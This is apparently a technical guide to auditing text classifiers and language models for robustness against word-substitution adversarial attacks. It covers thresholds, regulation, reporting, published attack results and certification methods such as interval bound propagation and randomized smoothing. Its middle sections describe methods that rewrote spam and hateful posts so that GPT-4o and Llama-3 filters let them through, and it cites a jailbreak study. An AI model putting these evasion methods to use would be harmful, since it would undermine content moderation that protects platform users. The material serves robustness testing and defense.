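The raw list of replacements in successful attacks is a poor guide to which words cause errors, because a greedy search often leaves in unnecessary changes. The tester should restore the original words one at a time and keep only the replacements that the error depends on. Common words will still top the list because the attack had more chances to change them. For a fairer test, the tester can take a suspect pair, such as "perfect" and "spotless", make that one swap in every text where it fits, and record how often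 the label flips. The same test works for inserting a single word, such as "online", which Xu and colleagues noticed.

### Setting a release threshold

There is no general pass mark for robustness. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, NIST's guide to attacks on AI systems (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), makes no recommendation on how much risk is tolerable because that depends so heavily on the application. The model's owner has to decide based on the consequences of an error.

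For a system with real opponents, the arithmetic can be simple. If people make $N$ deliberate attempts a month to get past a moderation filter, each success costs $c$, and the platform will accept losses of $B$, then the highest tolerable success rate is

$$r_{\max} = \frac{B}{N c}.$$

With 5,000 attempts, a cost of £4 in harm and staff time per success, and a limit of £4,000, the highest acceptable success rate is 20%. The model in the worked audit fails because its corrected success rate, itself a lower bound, was 25.2%, and even the low end of the interval is 22.1%. A corrected rate of 15% would be harder to judge, because valid failures that the search missed might raise the true rate above 20%. A cautious owner would then want the uncorrected rate to be below 20% as well.

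The same calculation greatly overestimates the loss when nobody is trying to fool the model. The bank's chatbot, for example, doesn't search thousands of wordings for the worst one. Suppose it produces 2,000 replies a year that contain advice and that the classifier would catch in their usual wording, and that each missed reply costs £500. Multiplying by the 59.8% success rate gives a loss of £598,000, but this assumes that every reply arrives in its most damaging form. Testing random rewordings from the allowed set gives a better estimate. If the classifier misses 1% of them, the expected loss is £10,000. The bank can still use the attack to find which wordings to fix.

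Real attackers may fall somewhere between these cases. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study of 4,600 samples that a commercial detector of phishing webpages had marked as uncertain. The study found 100 adversarial examples, made with simple tricks such as cropping and blurring images rather than with optimised searches. A company with logs like these can estimate how often people attack and how hard they try, though it should allow for attackers getting better.

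Where one kind of error does far more harm than the other, each class needs its own threshold. The owner should write the thresholds down before the audit, because someone who has already seen a 25% result may be inclined to accept it.

### What the law and standards require

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act covers robustness in high-risk AI systems, such as software that filters job applications. A film-review classifier would not normally count as high-risk. The text on the European Commission's *Article 15* page requires high-risk systems to have "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and suppliers to state accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use. It doesn't set a minimum figure or prescribe a test.

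Word-level adversarial examples seem to fall under two paragraphs. Paragraph 4 covers errors and inconsistencies that arise when a system interacts with people, which would include those caused by a customer's unlucky choice of words. Paragraph 5 covers outsiders who deliberately exploit a weakness. It names adversarial examples and calls for measures to prevent, detect and respond to them "where appropriate". Separate audits for ordinary and hostile writers would match this division. Nolte et al., in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, find shortcomings in these provisions and try to match the legal terms to those researchers use.

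As of December 2026, Article 15 does not yet apply. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), dated 8 July and now in force, applies it from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws regulate. Systems on the market before those dates come under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards. However, suppliers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.

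Technical standards are supposed to fill in the detail, and a system that conforms to them will be presumed to meet the law. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, only one of these standards for high-risk systems, on quality management, has been published, and the rest are still in development.

In the United States, NIST's guide is voluntary. It mainly gives testers a shared vocabulary. It classifies word-level adversarial examples as "evasion attacks" and distinguishes black-box attacks that use confidence scores from those that use only the final label. The guide also says that results in the field are "routinely incomparable" because researchers use different assumptions and methods.

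Other official guidance mostly concerns ordinary benchmarks. NIST announced a draft on automated tests of language models in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* and took comments on it until 31 March 2026. A best-practice document from NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, excludes adversarial probing from its scope. *Audit Cards* (2025) found that most regulations and frameworks lack guidance on rigorous reporting, and proposed a structured format for an audit's main claims and the reasons behind them.

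### What the report must state

Morris and colleagues built TextAttack partly because small details missing from papers made attacks hard to reproduce. The gap between TextFooler's published word-similarity threshold and the one in its code is a good example. For another team to repeat an audit, the report has to give:

- the exact model version and, for a large language model, the full prompt, the sampling settings and the dates of the test
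- where the texts came from, how the tester sampled them, and how many belong to each class
- what the attack could see (labels, confidence scores or weights)
- the attack's goal, its source of replacement words, every constraint with its threshold and the name of any encoder, and the search method with all its settings
- the software version, the random seeds and the query limit per text
- the number of texts skipped, broken and not broken, for each attack, for all attacks combined and for each class
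- the averages for words changed and queries, with a note of whether they include failed searches
- how many altered texts people read, the instructions they had, how they labelled the unaltered controls, and how many texts they couldn't decide on
- error rates for repeated identical requests and for random allowed changes
- confidence intervals and the method behind them
- the release threshold, the costs it rests on, and the date when the owner set it
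- every original text with its altered versions, the model's outputs and the raters' labels, or, if publishing them would help attackers, how another auditor can get access to them

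## What audits have found, from BERT to large language models

In the first audits of BERT, swapping a few words cut classifiers' accuracy from about 90% to about 10%. The table below collects results for TextFooler and BERT-Attack from four papers. Two rows come from *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* by Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021), who attacked 1,000 texts from each dataset and reported success rates. The formula $A(1-s)$ converts these rates to after-attack accuracies. The entailment rows come from *RL-ATTACK* by Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), who list the two older attacks as baselines for a new one and give no accuracy before the attack.

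| Dataset | Before | After TextFooler | After BERT-Attack | Reported by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MR (film-review sentences) | 86.0% | 11.5% | – | Jin and colleagues |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 90.9% | – | 11.4% | Li and colleagues |
| AG News (news topics) | 94.6% | 14.2% | 19.5% | Hauser and colleagues |
| Yelp (reviews under 80 words) | 97.3% | 9.3% | 6.4% | Hauser and colleagues |
| SNLI (entailment) | – | 4.0% | 5.7% | Chen, Zhang and colleagues |
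| MNLI (entailment) | – | 9.6% | 7.9% | Chen, Zhang and colleagues |

SNLI has three labels, so guessing would get about a third of the answers right. BERT's 4% is far below that because the attack keeps trying wordings until BERT gets one wrong. The newer attack lowered BERT's accuracy on both entailment datasets to about 2% or less, using around 15 queries per text. But it has no rule about grammar, and in one published example of a successful attack, it replaced a full stop with the letter "g", so the sentence ended in "peopleg".

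Older networks were even more fragile than BERT, though the gap depends on the attack. Chen, Ji and Evans found that the genetic attack of Alzantot and colleagues succeeded about twice as often against an LSTM as against BERT. TextFooler succeeded on 97% of the texts that one LSTM sentiment classifier had classified correctly, and on 87% of the MR texts that BERT had classified correctly. These two figures come from different papers, so the exact gap means little, but pre-training seems to have helped much more against the genetic attack, which is the weaker of the two.

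### AdvGLUE

Each figure in the table depends on one attack's rules and includes its invalid examples. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial GLUE*, built a fixed test set, AdvGLUE, so that every model would face the same altered texts and people would have checked the labels. They started from five tasks in GLUE, a standard collection of language tests:

- SST-2, the sentiment of sentences from film reviews (1,420 test examples)
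- QQP, whether two questions ask the same thing (422)
- MNLI and RTE, whether one sentence follows from another (1,864 and 304)
- QNLI, whether a sentence answers a question (968)

Fourteen methods produced the examples. About half of the 4,978 test examples come from word-level methods, including TextFooler, BERT-Attack and the particle swarm attack of Zang and colleagues, although 933 of these word-level examples rely on typos. The rest rewrite the sentence, add distracting text or come from human writers.

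Wang and colleagues ran automatic attacks that altered words or sentence structure against BERT, RoBERTa and a group of RoBERTa models, and kept only the examples that fooled all three. They discarded word-level examples with more than 15% of the words changed. Five trained crowd workers then labelled each remaining example, which was kept only if at least four agreed on the original label. The table shows the attack success rates before and after filtering, averaged over the three models.

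| Task | TextFooler, before | TextFooler, after | BERT-Attack, before | BERT-Attack, after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SST-2 | 95.4% | 9.0% | 39.8% | 4.0% |
| MNLI | 61.5% | 1.6% | 65.0% | 2.6% |
| RTE | 75.7% | 8.1% | 72.1% | 5.6% |
| QNLI | 67.0% | 2.9% | 60.5% | 2.7% |
| QQP | 48.6% | 1.7% | 43.7% | 0.8% |

Of the generated examples that passed the automatic filters and reached the crowd workers, roughly 50% to 70% were invalid or ambiguous. The workers disagreed on 30% to 40%, and the label had changed in another 20% to 30%. That is still bad, but the paper's summary gives a figure of around 90% for generated examples that changed the meaning or misled the human annotators, which its own breakdown doesn't support. The automatic filters removed 60% to 80% of the examples because they failed to fool all three models or changed too many words, and neither makes an example invalid.

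Every model that Wang and colleagues tested scored far lower on AdvGLUE than on the ordinary tasks.

| Model | Average on GLUE | Average on AdvGLUE |
| --- | --- | --- |
| BERT (large) | 85.8 | 33.7 |
| ELECTRA (large) | 93.2 | 41.7 |
| RoBERTa (large) | 91.4 | 50.2 |
| T5 (large) | 90.4 | 56.8 |
| ALBERT (XXLarge) | 91.9 | 59.2 |
| DeBERTa (large) | 92.7 | 60.9 |

BERT did worse than random guessing on every task, partly because the examples were chosen for fooling a BERT model and RoBERTa models. ELECTRA was not used to choose the examples and still lost more than 50 points, so the models share many weaknesses. Training methods meant to make models more robust did little. One of them, SMART, raised RoBERTa's average to 53.7 but lowered BERT's to 30.3.

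Word substitutions were among the easier parts of the test. DeBERTa got 65% of the TextFooler examples and 68% of the BERT-Attack examples right, but only 23% of the ANLI examples, which people wrote to fool entailment models.

Wang and colleagues also report human accuracy of 85% to 92% on the filtered examples. This is weak evidence of a large human lead, because their method gives an expected score of at least 80% however hard the texts are. They used only examples on which at least four of the five workers agreed, and measured accuracy by comparing one randomly chosen worker with the majority.

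### Was the fragility overstated?

Hauser and colleagues attributed the attacks' success more to bad replacements than to weaknesses in BERT. They showed crowd workers 100 word swaps from each of four attacks, with some of the surrounding text, and asked them to rate from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that the change preserved the meaning. They counted a swap as valid if its average rating was above 5 ("somewhat agree"). By this test, 24% of TextFooler's swaps were valid, 13% of PWWS's, 7% of BERT-Attack's and 3% of BAE's.

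Most attacks change several words, and Hauser and colleagues accept an altered text only if every swap in it is valid. If a share $q$ of swaps is valid and a share $p(i)$ of the successful attacks change $i$ words, the valid share of altered texts is roughly

$$\sum_i p(i)\, q^i.$$

A text in which TextFooler swaps one word has a 24% chance of being valid. The chance falls to about 6% with two swaps and about 1% with three. Averaged over the numbers of swaps that occurred, about 4% of TextFooler's successful attacks were valid, and about 1% of BAE's. The paper's headline figure, that 96% to 99% of the attacks fail to preserve meaning, comes from these averages.

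They also found that adding randomly chosen neighbouring words to BERT's training texts lowered TextFooler's success rate on Yelp from 90% to 30%. They concluded that the attacks had mostly been feeding BERT unfamiliar text, and that BERT is "a lot more robust" than earlier research suggested.

The formula treats swaps as independent. Hauser and colleagues think this makes their estimate too high, because an attack's later swaps tend to be weaker and readers judge texts with several changes more harshly. But the estimate could also be too low if good swaps cluster in the same texts, because more texts would then contain only good swaps than the formula predicts.

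A bigger problem is that these audits tested whether meaning was preserved, and an attack can change a text's meaning without changing its label. In the survey by Dyrmishi and colleagues, readers still gave TextFooler's altered reviews the correct label 86% of the time, which is compatible with the audits' findings on meaning.

Nobody seems to have answered the paper point by point. AdvGLUE, from the same year, comes closest to a reply, because its human-checked examples still caused large drops in accuracy. It shows that valid failures exist and that different models share them, but it is weaker evidence of how common they are. After filtering, TextFooler had a usable example for 9% of SST-2 sentences and under 2% of MNLI pairs. These low figures are underestimates, because the filters removed valid examples that fooled only one or two of the three models.

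A success rate of 85% is an overstatement if it is taken to mean that BERT misreads 85% of texts after a harmless rewording. This criticism is much weaker for a spam filter or a moderation system, because an altered message that is still spam or prohibited content does harm even if some details have changed.

### Later models on the same test

In *aiXamine*, Deniz, Popovic and colleagues (2025) ran AdvGLUE on large language models that had not been trained specifically for its tasks. They used 576 examples, probably from the small portion that Wang and colleagues had published, so the newer models may have seen some of them in training. The first column of figures comes from another test in the same paper. For that test, they replaced modern words in SST-2 sentences with Shakespearean ones ("do" became "doth") without searching for changes that would fool a model.

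| Model | SST-2, Shakespearean words | SST-2, AdvGLUE | MNLI, AdvGLUE | QNLI, AdvGLUE | QQP, AdvGLUE | RTE, AdvGLUE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 90.1% | 66.2% | 50.4% | 77.0% | 71.8% | 90.1% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 90.3% | 63.5% | 74.4% | 79.1% | 75.6% | 91.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 91.3% | 67.6% | 77.7% | 69.6% | 75.6% | 87.7% |
| Grok 3 | 93.6% | 79.7% | 53.7% | 75.0% | 75.6% | 90.1% |
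| Llama 3.1 8B | 88.5% | 53.4% | 56.2% | 73.7% | 76.9% | 81.5% |

These scores are mostly higher than DeBERTa's from 2021, but the two sets of examples differ, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. Each task has little more than a hundred examples, so each score also has a margin of error of about 8 points.

The paper gives no accuracy on the unaltered originals, which makes most of the columns hard to interpret. GPT-4o's 50% on MNLI could come from the attacks or from a different interpretation of "follows from". The SST-2 results are clearer because GPT-4o got 90% of the Shakespearean sentences right despite their strange vocabulary, but only 66% of the AdvGLUE sentences. AdvGLUE selected its automatic examples because they fooled BERT and RoBERTa, so this gap suggests that some weaknesses of small classifiers persist in much larger models. The comparison isn't exact, because AdvGLUE's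 SST-2 examples also include typos, added web addresses and sentences written by people.

AdvGLUE++ is a successor to AdvGLUE with 38,054 examples. GPT-4o, DeepSeek Chat, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Grok 3 all scored between 43% and 50% on its QQP and RTE tasks, where random guessing between the two labels would score about 50%. Either the examples are extremely hard or many of the labels are wrong, and the scores alone don't show which.

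A low score can also come from how a model formats its answers. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, retrained on reasoning examples from DeepSeek-R1, scored exactly 0% on AdvGLUE's SST-2 and RTE, probably because it didn't give its answers in the form the scoring program expected. Auditors who test large language models as classifiers should therefore count unusable answers separately from wrong ones.

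### GPT-4o and Llama 3 as content filters

In November 2025, Sultana and colleagues published an audit of GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B on four classification tasks: spam, hateful or offensive tweets, toxic comments and fake news. They took 100 texts from each of four datasets and 300 from a second spam dataset, all from the harmful class, and attacked those the model had classified correctly.

Their main attack used language models to work out why the target had flagged a text and to rewrite it accordingly, in up to eight rounds. It changed whole sentences as well as single words. For comparison, they ran PromptAttack, an older method in which a language model makes small edits, such as typos and synonym swaps, or paraphrases the text without first working out why it was flagged. The table gives the attack success rates.

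| Dataset | Guided rewriting, GPT-4o | Guided rewriting, Llama-3-70B | PromptAttack, GPT-4o | PromptAttack, Llama-3-70B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SMS spam | 51.5% | 63.5% | 1.0% | 0% |
| Other spam | 47.4% | 61.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Hateful or offensive tweets | 96.8% | 98.9% | 0% | 1.1% |
| Toxic comments | 75.0% | 86.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Fake news | 65.5% | 100% | 1.2% | 0% |

PromptAttack succeeded about three times in 1,300 attempts. The attack may simply have been too weak, though Sultana and colleagues take the result as a sign that modern models aren't easily misled by small changes. LBA, the label-only attack, fooled GPT-4o mini on 71.7% of film reviews. GPT-4o mini is a smaller model, the task was different, and LBA's short examples often lost their original sentiment. Still, PromptAttack's near-zero success rate isn't good evidence that word substitution no longer works. Sultana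 and colleagues did not run TextFooler or any similar search, noting that such attacks need confidence scores, which modern language models don't expose.

The high success rates for guided rewriting need as much caution. In the printed example for an offensive tweet, the instructions were to remove the offensive language, and the result called a woman "this person" instead of using a slur. A filter may be right to let the new tweet through. The spam results are more convincing because a softened advertisement is still spam. In those tests, the attack succeeded against GPT-4o about half the time.

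Sultana and colleagues also tested the successful rewrites on other classifiers that hadn't been used to make them. These were smaller models built for classification, so the test doesn't show transfer from one large language model to another. The rewrites made against GPT-4o fooled these classifiers 68% to 100% of the time, with 100% on the tweets. Those made against Llama fooled them 82% to 100% of the time, with 100% on both the tweets and the fake news. For both the tweets and the fake news, the original label may no longer fit the rewritten text.

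They then tested three defenses:

- A perplexity filter flags text that a language model finds improbable. Set to flag at most 1% of ordinary texts, it missed at least 91% of the guided rewrites, because they read like normal prose.
- A language model asked to spot manipulated inputs missed at least 95% of them, and wrongly flagged between 6% and 31% of the unaltered texts.
- Paraphrasing each text before classifying it restored the correct answer for 16% to 25% of the spam, but for at most 10% of the other texts.

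The first two defenses check for signs of tampering, and fluent text has few of them. Paraphrasing should work better against odd synonyms because it would tend to remove them, but this audit did not test that.

### Edits that hurt one model more than its rivals

Word changes can also distort a comparison between models. In *Selective Adversarial Attacks on LLM Benchmarks*, Dubrovsky, Gubina and colleagues (2025) edited 285 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, and left the answer options unchanged. Using three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, they tried to make one fail while the other two kept their scores.

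An ordinary BAE attack on Qwen2-7B cut its accuracy from 74% to 52%, and the two other models, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, lost 8 or 9 points on the same edited questions. The researchers then added a rule that an edit counted only if the other models still answered correctly. Under this rule, Qwen fell to 47% and Mistral fell from 59% to 51%, so Qwen went from 15 points ahead of Mistral to 4 points behind. When the attack targeted Mistral instead, Mistral fell from 59% to 46%, while Qwen stayed at 74% and Llama rose from 69% to 71%.

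The rule also provides some evidence that a changed question is still valid. BAE often changes the meaning of a text, which may change the right answer. If two other models still choose the original answer, it is probably still right. An auditor could use this as a cheap first check on validity before paying human readers, although models that have memorised a public test might give the original answer even when it no longer fits the question.

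Character-level edits generally did less damage. The direction of the results is plausible, but the numbers are rough. With 285 questions, a score has a margin of error of 5 or 6 points. Several entries for the selective attack cover only college chemistry. Two tables also give different figures for the ordinary BAE attack on Qwen2-7B, 52% and 69%.

### Work from 2026

A search of research papers up to early December 2026 found no word-substitution tests of models that were released that year and used as classifiers. Researchers still mostly run the standard attacks on small models. In September 2025, *Differential Robustness in Transformer Language Models* applied TextFooler and BERT-Attack to models with 110 to 250 million parameters. Chen, Zhang and colleagues attacked GPT-5.4-mini, but they were testing whether it would stop refusing harmful requests. They left out stronger commercial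 models because the providers might have banned their accounts.

The closest recent evidence comes from *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (October 2026), which reported a check of ordinary rewording on 262 prompts for a decision-making task. Two language models confirmed that each paraphrase kept the original's meaning and constraints, and four tested models then answered each paraphrase four times. The rewording produced no statistically reliable shift in their choices. Nobody selected the paraphrases for their effect on the answers, so the result describes typical rewording and doesn't show how much the worst paraphrase could change the models' choices.

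*perturber* (2026), a tool for making such paraphrases automatically, includes twelve examples in which rewording a science question changed a model's answer. They show that this can happen, but twelve chosen examples can't show how often.

The "input sequence variations" in *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (Maloyan, 2026) are mainly malicious instructions and hidden triggers planted in training. These are different problems from replacing a word with a synonym, so the work is less directly relevant than its title suggests.

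### What carries over to current models

The need to check validity is the finding that most clearly still applies when large language models write the examples. A model can produce a fluent rewrite that the original label no longer fits, and the fluency makes this harder to notice than awkward wording like "some clever smithereens".

The difference between random and chosen word changes also seems to hold, at least up to the models of early 2025. Those models handled odd vocabulary well but did much worse on texts selected because they had fooled other models. A bank that moves its financial-advice check from BERT to a large language model can therefore expect fewer errors on everyday wording, but it shouldn't assume that a determined search for adversarial examples will find none.

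TextFooler's success rates of 85% or 90% against BERT don't predict how often it would fool a 2026 model, and no one appears to have measured that rate with human-checked examples. It is also unknown whether adversarial examples transfer between current large models, or whether letting a model reason before it answers protects it from a misleading synonym. Researchers have applied synonym swaps to ranking models too, according to *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026), so these gaps matter for search engines as well as classifiers. Until these questions are answered, a company that relies on a current model has to run its own audit.

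## Proving that no allowed change alters the answer

A certificate is a proof that the model answers correctly on every allowed version of a text, including those that no attack has tried. Suppose a tester runs an attack and a proof method on the same texts with the same allowed set. The true robust accuracy is the share of texts on which the model is right for every allowed version, and it must lie between the two results:

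$$\text{certified accuracy} \;\le\; \text{true robust accuracy} \;\le\; \text{after-attack accuracy}.$$

The right-hand figure is too high if the attack missed errors, and the left-hand figure is too low if the proof method failed on safe texts. Jia and colleagues measured both on 1,000 IMDB reviews for a convolutional network (CNN), which reads text through short sliding windows.

| How they trained the CNN | After genetic attack | Certified |
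| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary training | 7.9% | 0.1% |
| With random allowed versions added | 35.2% | 0.3% |
| To make the proof succeed | 75.0% | 74.2% |

In the last row, the robust accuracy on these reviews is known to within 0.8 points. In the middle row, it could be between 0.3% and 35.2%, and only a better attack or a better proof could narrow that range.

A certificate covers every member of the allowed set and nothing outside it, so the model may still fail on a good synonym that is missing from the tester's lists. If the lists wrongly allow "baffling" in place of "riveting", a certificate guarantees that the model will still classify a positive review as positive after the swap, though that label may no longer be correct.

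### Checking every version

The simplest proof is to run the model on the whole allowed set. That works for the five-word review with 27 versions, but not for a typical film review. It becomes feasible again if the rules limit how many words may change. With $n$ replaceable words and $M$ replacements for each, the number of versions with exactly $k$ words changed is

$$\binom{n}{k} M^k.$$

The table gives the totals for eight replacements per word, with the time they take at 1,000 queries a second.

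| Words changed | 20-word text | 200-word text |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One | 160 (under a second) | 1,600 (2 seconds) |
| Up to two | 12,320 (12 seconds) | 1.3 million (21 minutes) |
| Up to three | 596,000 (10 minutes) | 674 million (8 days) |

The possible combinations of typos multiply in the same way. In *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation*, Huang, Stanforth and colleagues (2019) counted 2,951 versions of one short sentence with up to three letters replaced by adjacent letters on the keyboard.

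*TextVerifier* (Sun and Ruan, 2023) automates this kind of check. The program tries every one-word swap, then every pair of swaps, and so on, while a separate search looks for errors that need more changes. At any moment, it gives the user a lower and an upper bound on how many swaps it takes to change the model's answer. For one Yelp review, the bounds were 1 and 9 after the program had tried all the single swaps, and both were 3 after it had tried all the triples.

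Sun and Ruan ran the program on 1,000 texts. BERT classified almost 900 of them correctly, and checking up to two swaps settled more than 850 of those. A text normally counts as settled when the program has found an error and ruled out errors with fewer changes, so one or two swaps were enough to make BERT wrong on most of these texts. On the MR film reviews, the errors found in BERT needed only 1.57 changes on average. Sun and Ruan also had to limit the length of the texts and the number of synonyms.

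Exhaustive checking needs only the model's outputs, so it works on a model of any size. The model must always give the same answer to the same input, because otherwise a correct answer on one run doesn't prove that the next will be correct.

### Interval bound propagation

For every number inside the network, interval bound propagation (IBP) computes a range that holds for all the versions at once, so there is no need to try them one by one. Jia et al. and Huang et al. both adapted IBP from image classifiers to text in 2019.

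The two-word review "great film" can illustrate the calculation. The tester allows "good" or "fine" for "great" and "movie" for "film", which makes six versions. Each word has an invented embedding of two numbers. For each word, the classifier doubles the first number and subtracts the second. It then adds the results for both words and subtracts 0.2. A score above zero means the review is classified as positive.

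| Word | Embedding | Contribution to the score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| great | (1.0, 0.2) | 1.8 |
| good | (0.8, 0.6) | 1.0 |
| fine | (0.5, 0.1) | 0.9 |
| film | (0.3, 0.4) | 0.2 |
| movie | (0.2, 0.1) | 0.3 |

"Great film" scores 1.8 + 0.2 − 0.2 = 1.8. IBP begins by drawing the smallest box around the embeddings allowed at each position. If $\phi(w)_j$ is the $j$-th number in the embedding of word $w$, the sides of the box at position $i$ are

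$$\ell_{ij} = \min_{w \in S_i(x)} \phi(w)_j, \qquad u_{ij} = \max_{w \in S_i(x)} \phi(w)_j.$$

The box for the first word runs from 0.5 to 1.0 in one direction and from 0.1 to 0.6 in the other. For the second word, the ranges are 0.2 to 0.3 and 0.1 to 0.4.

The next step pushes the boxes through the network. A layer that computes a weighted sum $a^{\top}z + b$ turns a box with sides $\ell$ and $u$ into the range $\mu \pm r$, where

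$$\mu = a^{\top}\frac{\ell + u}{2} + b, \qquad r = |a|^{\top}\frac{u - \ell}{2}.$$

Here $\mu$ is 1.2 and $r$ is 1.0, so the score lies between 0.2 and 2.2. The whole range is above zero, which proves that all six versions get a positive label.

The lowest score of any real version is 0.9, for "fine film". The bound of 0.2 is lower because the first box contains the point (0.5, 0.6), which combines the first number of "fine" with the second number of "good" and matches no actual word. If the classifier subtracted 0.6 instead of 0.2, the bound would be −0.2 and the proof would fail, although every version would still score at least 0.5. A failed proof is therefore not evidence that the classifier gets any version wrong.

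Deeper networks repeat the second step at each layer. Many layers replace negative numbers with zero, which never reverses the order of two values, so IBP simply applies the operation to both ends of the range. To multiply two uncertain numbers, it computes the four products of their end points and keeps the lowest and highest. At the end there is a range $[\ell_k, u_k]$ for each label's score, and the text earns a certificate if the correct label $y$ wins even in the worst case:

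$$\ell_y > \max_{k \neq y} u_k.$$

The calculation takes about as much computation as running the model twice. Jia and colleagues computed certificates for 1,000 reviews in 5 seconds, whereas the genetic attack took over three hours on the same reviews.

These boxes let every word change at once, so they are looser than necessary if the rules allow only a few changes. For a limit of $\delta$ changes, Huang and colleagues start from the versions with a single swap. If $x_0$ is the original text as a list of numbers and $p$ is a version with one swap, they stretch the difference to get $x_0 + \delta(p - x_0)$, pass each stretched version through the first layer, and take the lowest and highest values. In the example with $\delta = 1$, this gives a lowest score of exactly 0.9. With $\delta = 2$, it gives 0 because the calculation counts the damage from "fine" twice, and the plain box gives a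 better bound. The method is useful when only a few words in a long text may change.

### Why the bounds loosen with depth

IBP treats the numbers in a layer as if each could take its worst value independently. Suppose $x$ and $y$ both lie between −1 and 1. One layer computes $p = x + y$ and $q = x - y$, and the next computes $(p+q)/2$ and $(p-q)/2$, which equal $x$ and $y$, so the true ranges haven't changed. But IBP gives $p$ and $q$ a range of −2 to 2 each. It allows both to be 2 at once, which would require $x$ to be 2, and so it returns −2 to 2 for the outputs. Each such pair of layers doubles the width, so after ten pairs the computed range is 1,024 times too wide.

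The same thing happens in trained networks. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts*, studied small networks that read a text word by word. For tiny changes to the embeddings, IBP overstated the drop in the correct label's lead by a factor of 508 to 178,000. The ranges become useless with BERT, and *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) lists IBP's result there as "N.A." because the interval bound grows exponentially with depth.

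Training can tighten the bounds considerably. Jia and colleagues minimise

$$(1-\kappa)\, f(z) + \kappa\, u^{\text{final}}(z),$$

where $f(z)$ is the ordinary training loss on example $z$, $u^{\text{final}}(z)$ is IBP's upper bound on the loss over all allowed versions, and $\kappa$ sets the balance. The boxes start at zero size and grow to full size during training. Using full-size boxes from the start cost the CNN 5 points of certified accuracy. The network also needs a trainable layer that rearranges the word vectors before IBP draws the boxes, so that near-synonyms fit into small ones. Without that layer, the CNN never got above 52.2% certified accuracy on the development set.

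In Xie and Alanwar's experiments, training of this kind reduced the overstatement to a factor of about two. Such training also lowered the accuracy of Jia and colleagues' CNN on unaltered IMDB reviews from 89% to 81%, and each pass through the training data took two to four times as long.

When the genetic attack broke the ordinary CNN, the network's confidence in its original answer had been above 70% in 92% of cases. For the CNN trained to be provably robust, the figure was 14%. An operator could therefore catch many of that CNN's remaining failures by sending low-confidence texts to a person.

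Certified accuracy on small networks has changed little since. Using similar synonym lists, Xie and Alanwar obtained no certificates for their normally trained networks, and attacks showed only that the networks' robust accuracy was at most about 50%. Their most successful training set-up gave 83.7% ordinary accuracy on IMDB and certificates for 72.2% of reviews. Unlike earlier ones, these certificates still hold if someone puts any number of copies of a fixed passage in front of the review and swaps words in the passage too.

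### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing can certify much larger models, but it replaces the model with a new classifier that runs the original on many random versions of the text and returns the most common label. *SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020) makes these versions by swapping in random synonyms, while RanMASK hides random words. Both methods need only the model's outputs and work with BERT.

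The guarantee is easiest to derive for masking. Let each random version keep $k$ of the text's $L$ words and hide the rest, and let an attacker change $d$ words. If a random version happens to hide all $d$ of them, it is identical to one made from the original text, so the model's vote is the same. The vote can change only if the version keeps at least one altered word, which has probability

$$q = 1 - \binom{L-d}{k} \Big/ \binom{L}{k}.$$

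If a share $p_y$ of the votes on the original text goes to the correct label, at least $p_y - q$ still does after the attack. The correct label is certain to win if

$$p_y - q > \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

For a 20-word text with two words kept, $q$ is 10% for one altered word, 19.5% for two, 36.8% for four and 44.7% for five. A correct vote share of 95% would be enough to prove that altering any five words leaves the answer unchanged. The proof holds whatever the new words are, so the tester needs no synonym lists, but the model has to recognise the label from only two of the 20 words.

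Random substitution works in a similar way. Suppose each word has a list of ten random replacements, and the list for an allowed synonym shares nine of those ten. One swap can then change at most 10% of the votes, and $d$ swaps can change at most $1 - 0.9^d$. This limit passes 50% at seven swaps, so no certificate is possible for seven or more.

More overlap between the lists gives a stronger guarantee. If every word shared one list with its synonyms, their synonyms and so on, swaps would have no effect on the vote. But in a vocabulary of 50,000 words, Jia and colleagues found one chain of synonyms that linked 19,122 words, including "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible". A model that treated all of these alike would be perfectly robust but useless for reviews. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* makes much the same criticism of SAFER, whose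 random replacements connect many unrelated words. In the paper's comparison, SAFER gained some robustness only by lowering its clean accuracy from 96% to 82%. The paper's own method, CISS, certified 76.45% of IMDB reviews and 90.58% of Yelp reviews.

The tester can't count every random version, so $p_y$ has to come from a sample. If a share $\hat{p}$ of $n$ sampled votes is correct, then with confidence $1 - \alpha$

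$$p_y \ge \hat{p} - \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{2n}}.$$

When $\alpha$ = 0.1% and 95% of the sampled votes are correct, 100 votes give a bound on $p_y$ of 76.4%, which certifies two altered words in the masking example. With 1,000 votes, the bound rises to 89.1%, which certifies four, and 10,000 votes would still certify only four.

The 0.1% is the chance that an unlucky sample leads the test to certify a text it shouldn't, not the share of altered texts that fool the model. Someone who tests 1,000 texts this way should expect at most about one false certificate.

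The guarantee also applies only to the vote, not to the original model. A company that wants the protection has to run the vote on every live text, so a platform with a million comments a day and 1,000 votes per comment would run its model a billion times a day.

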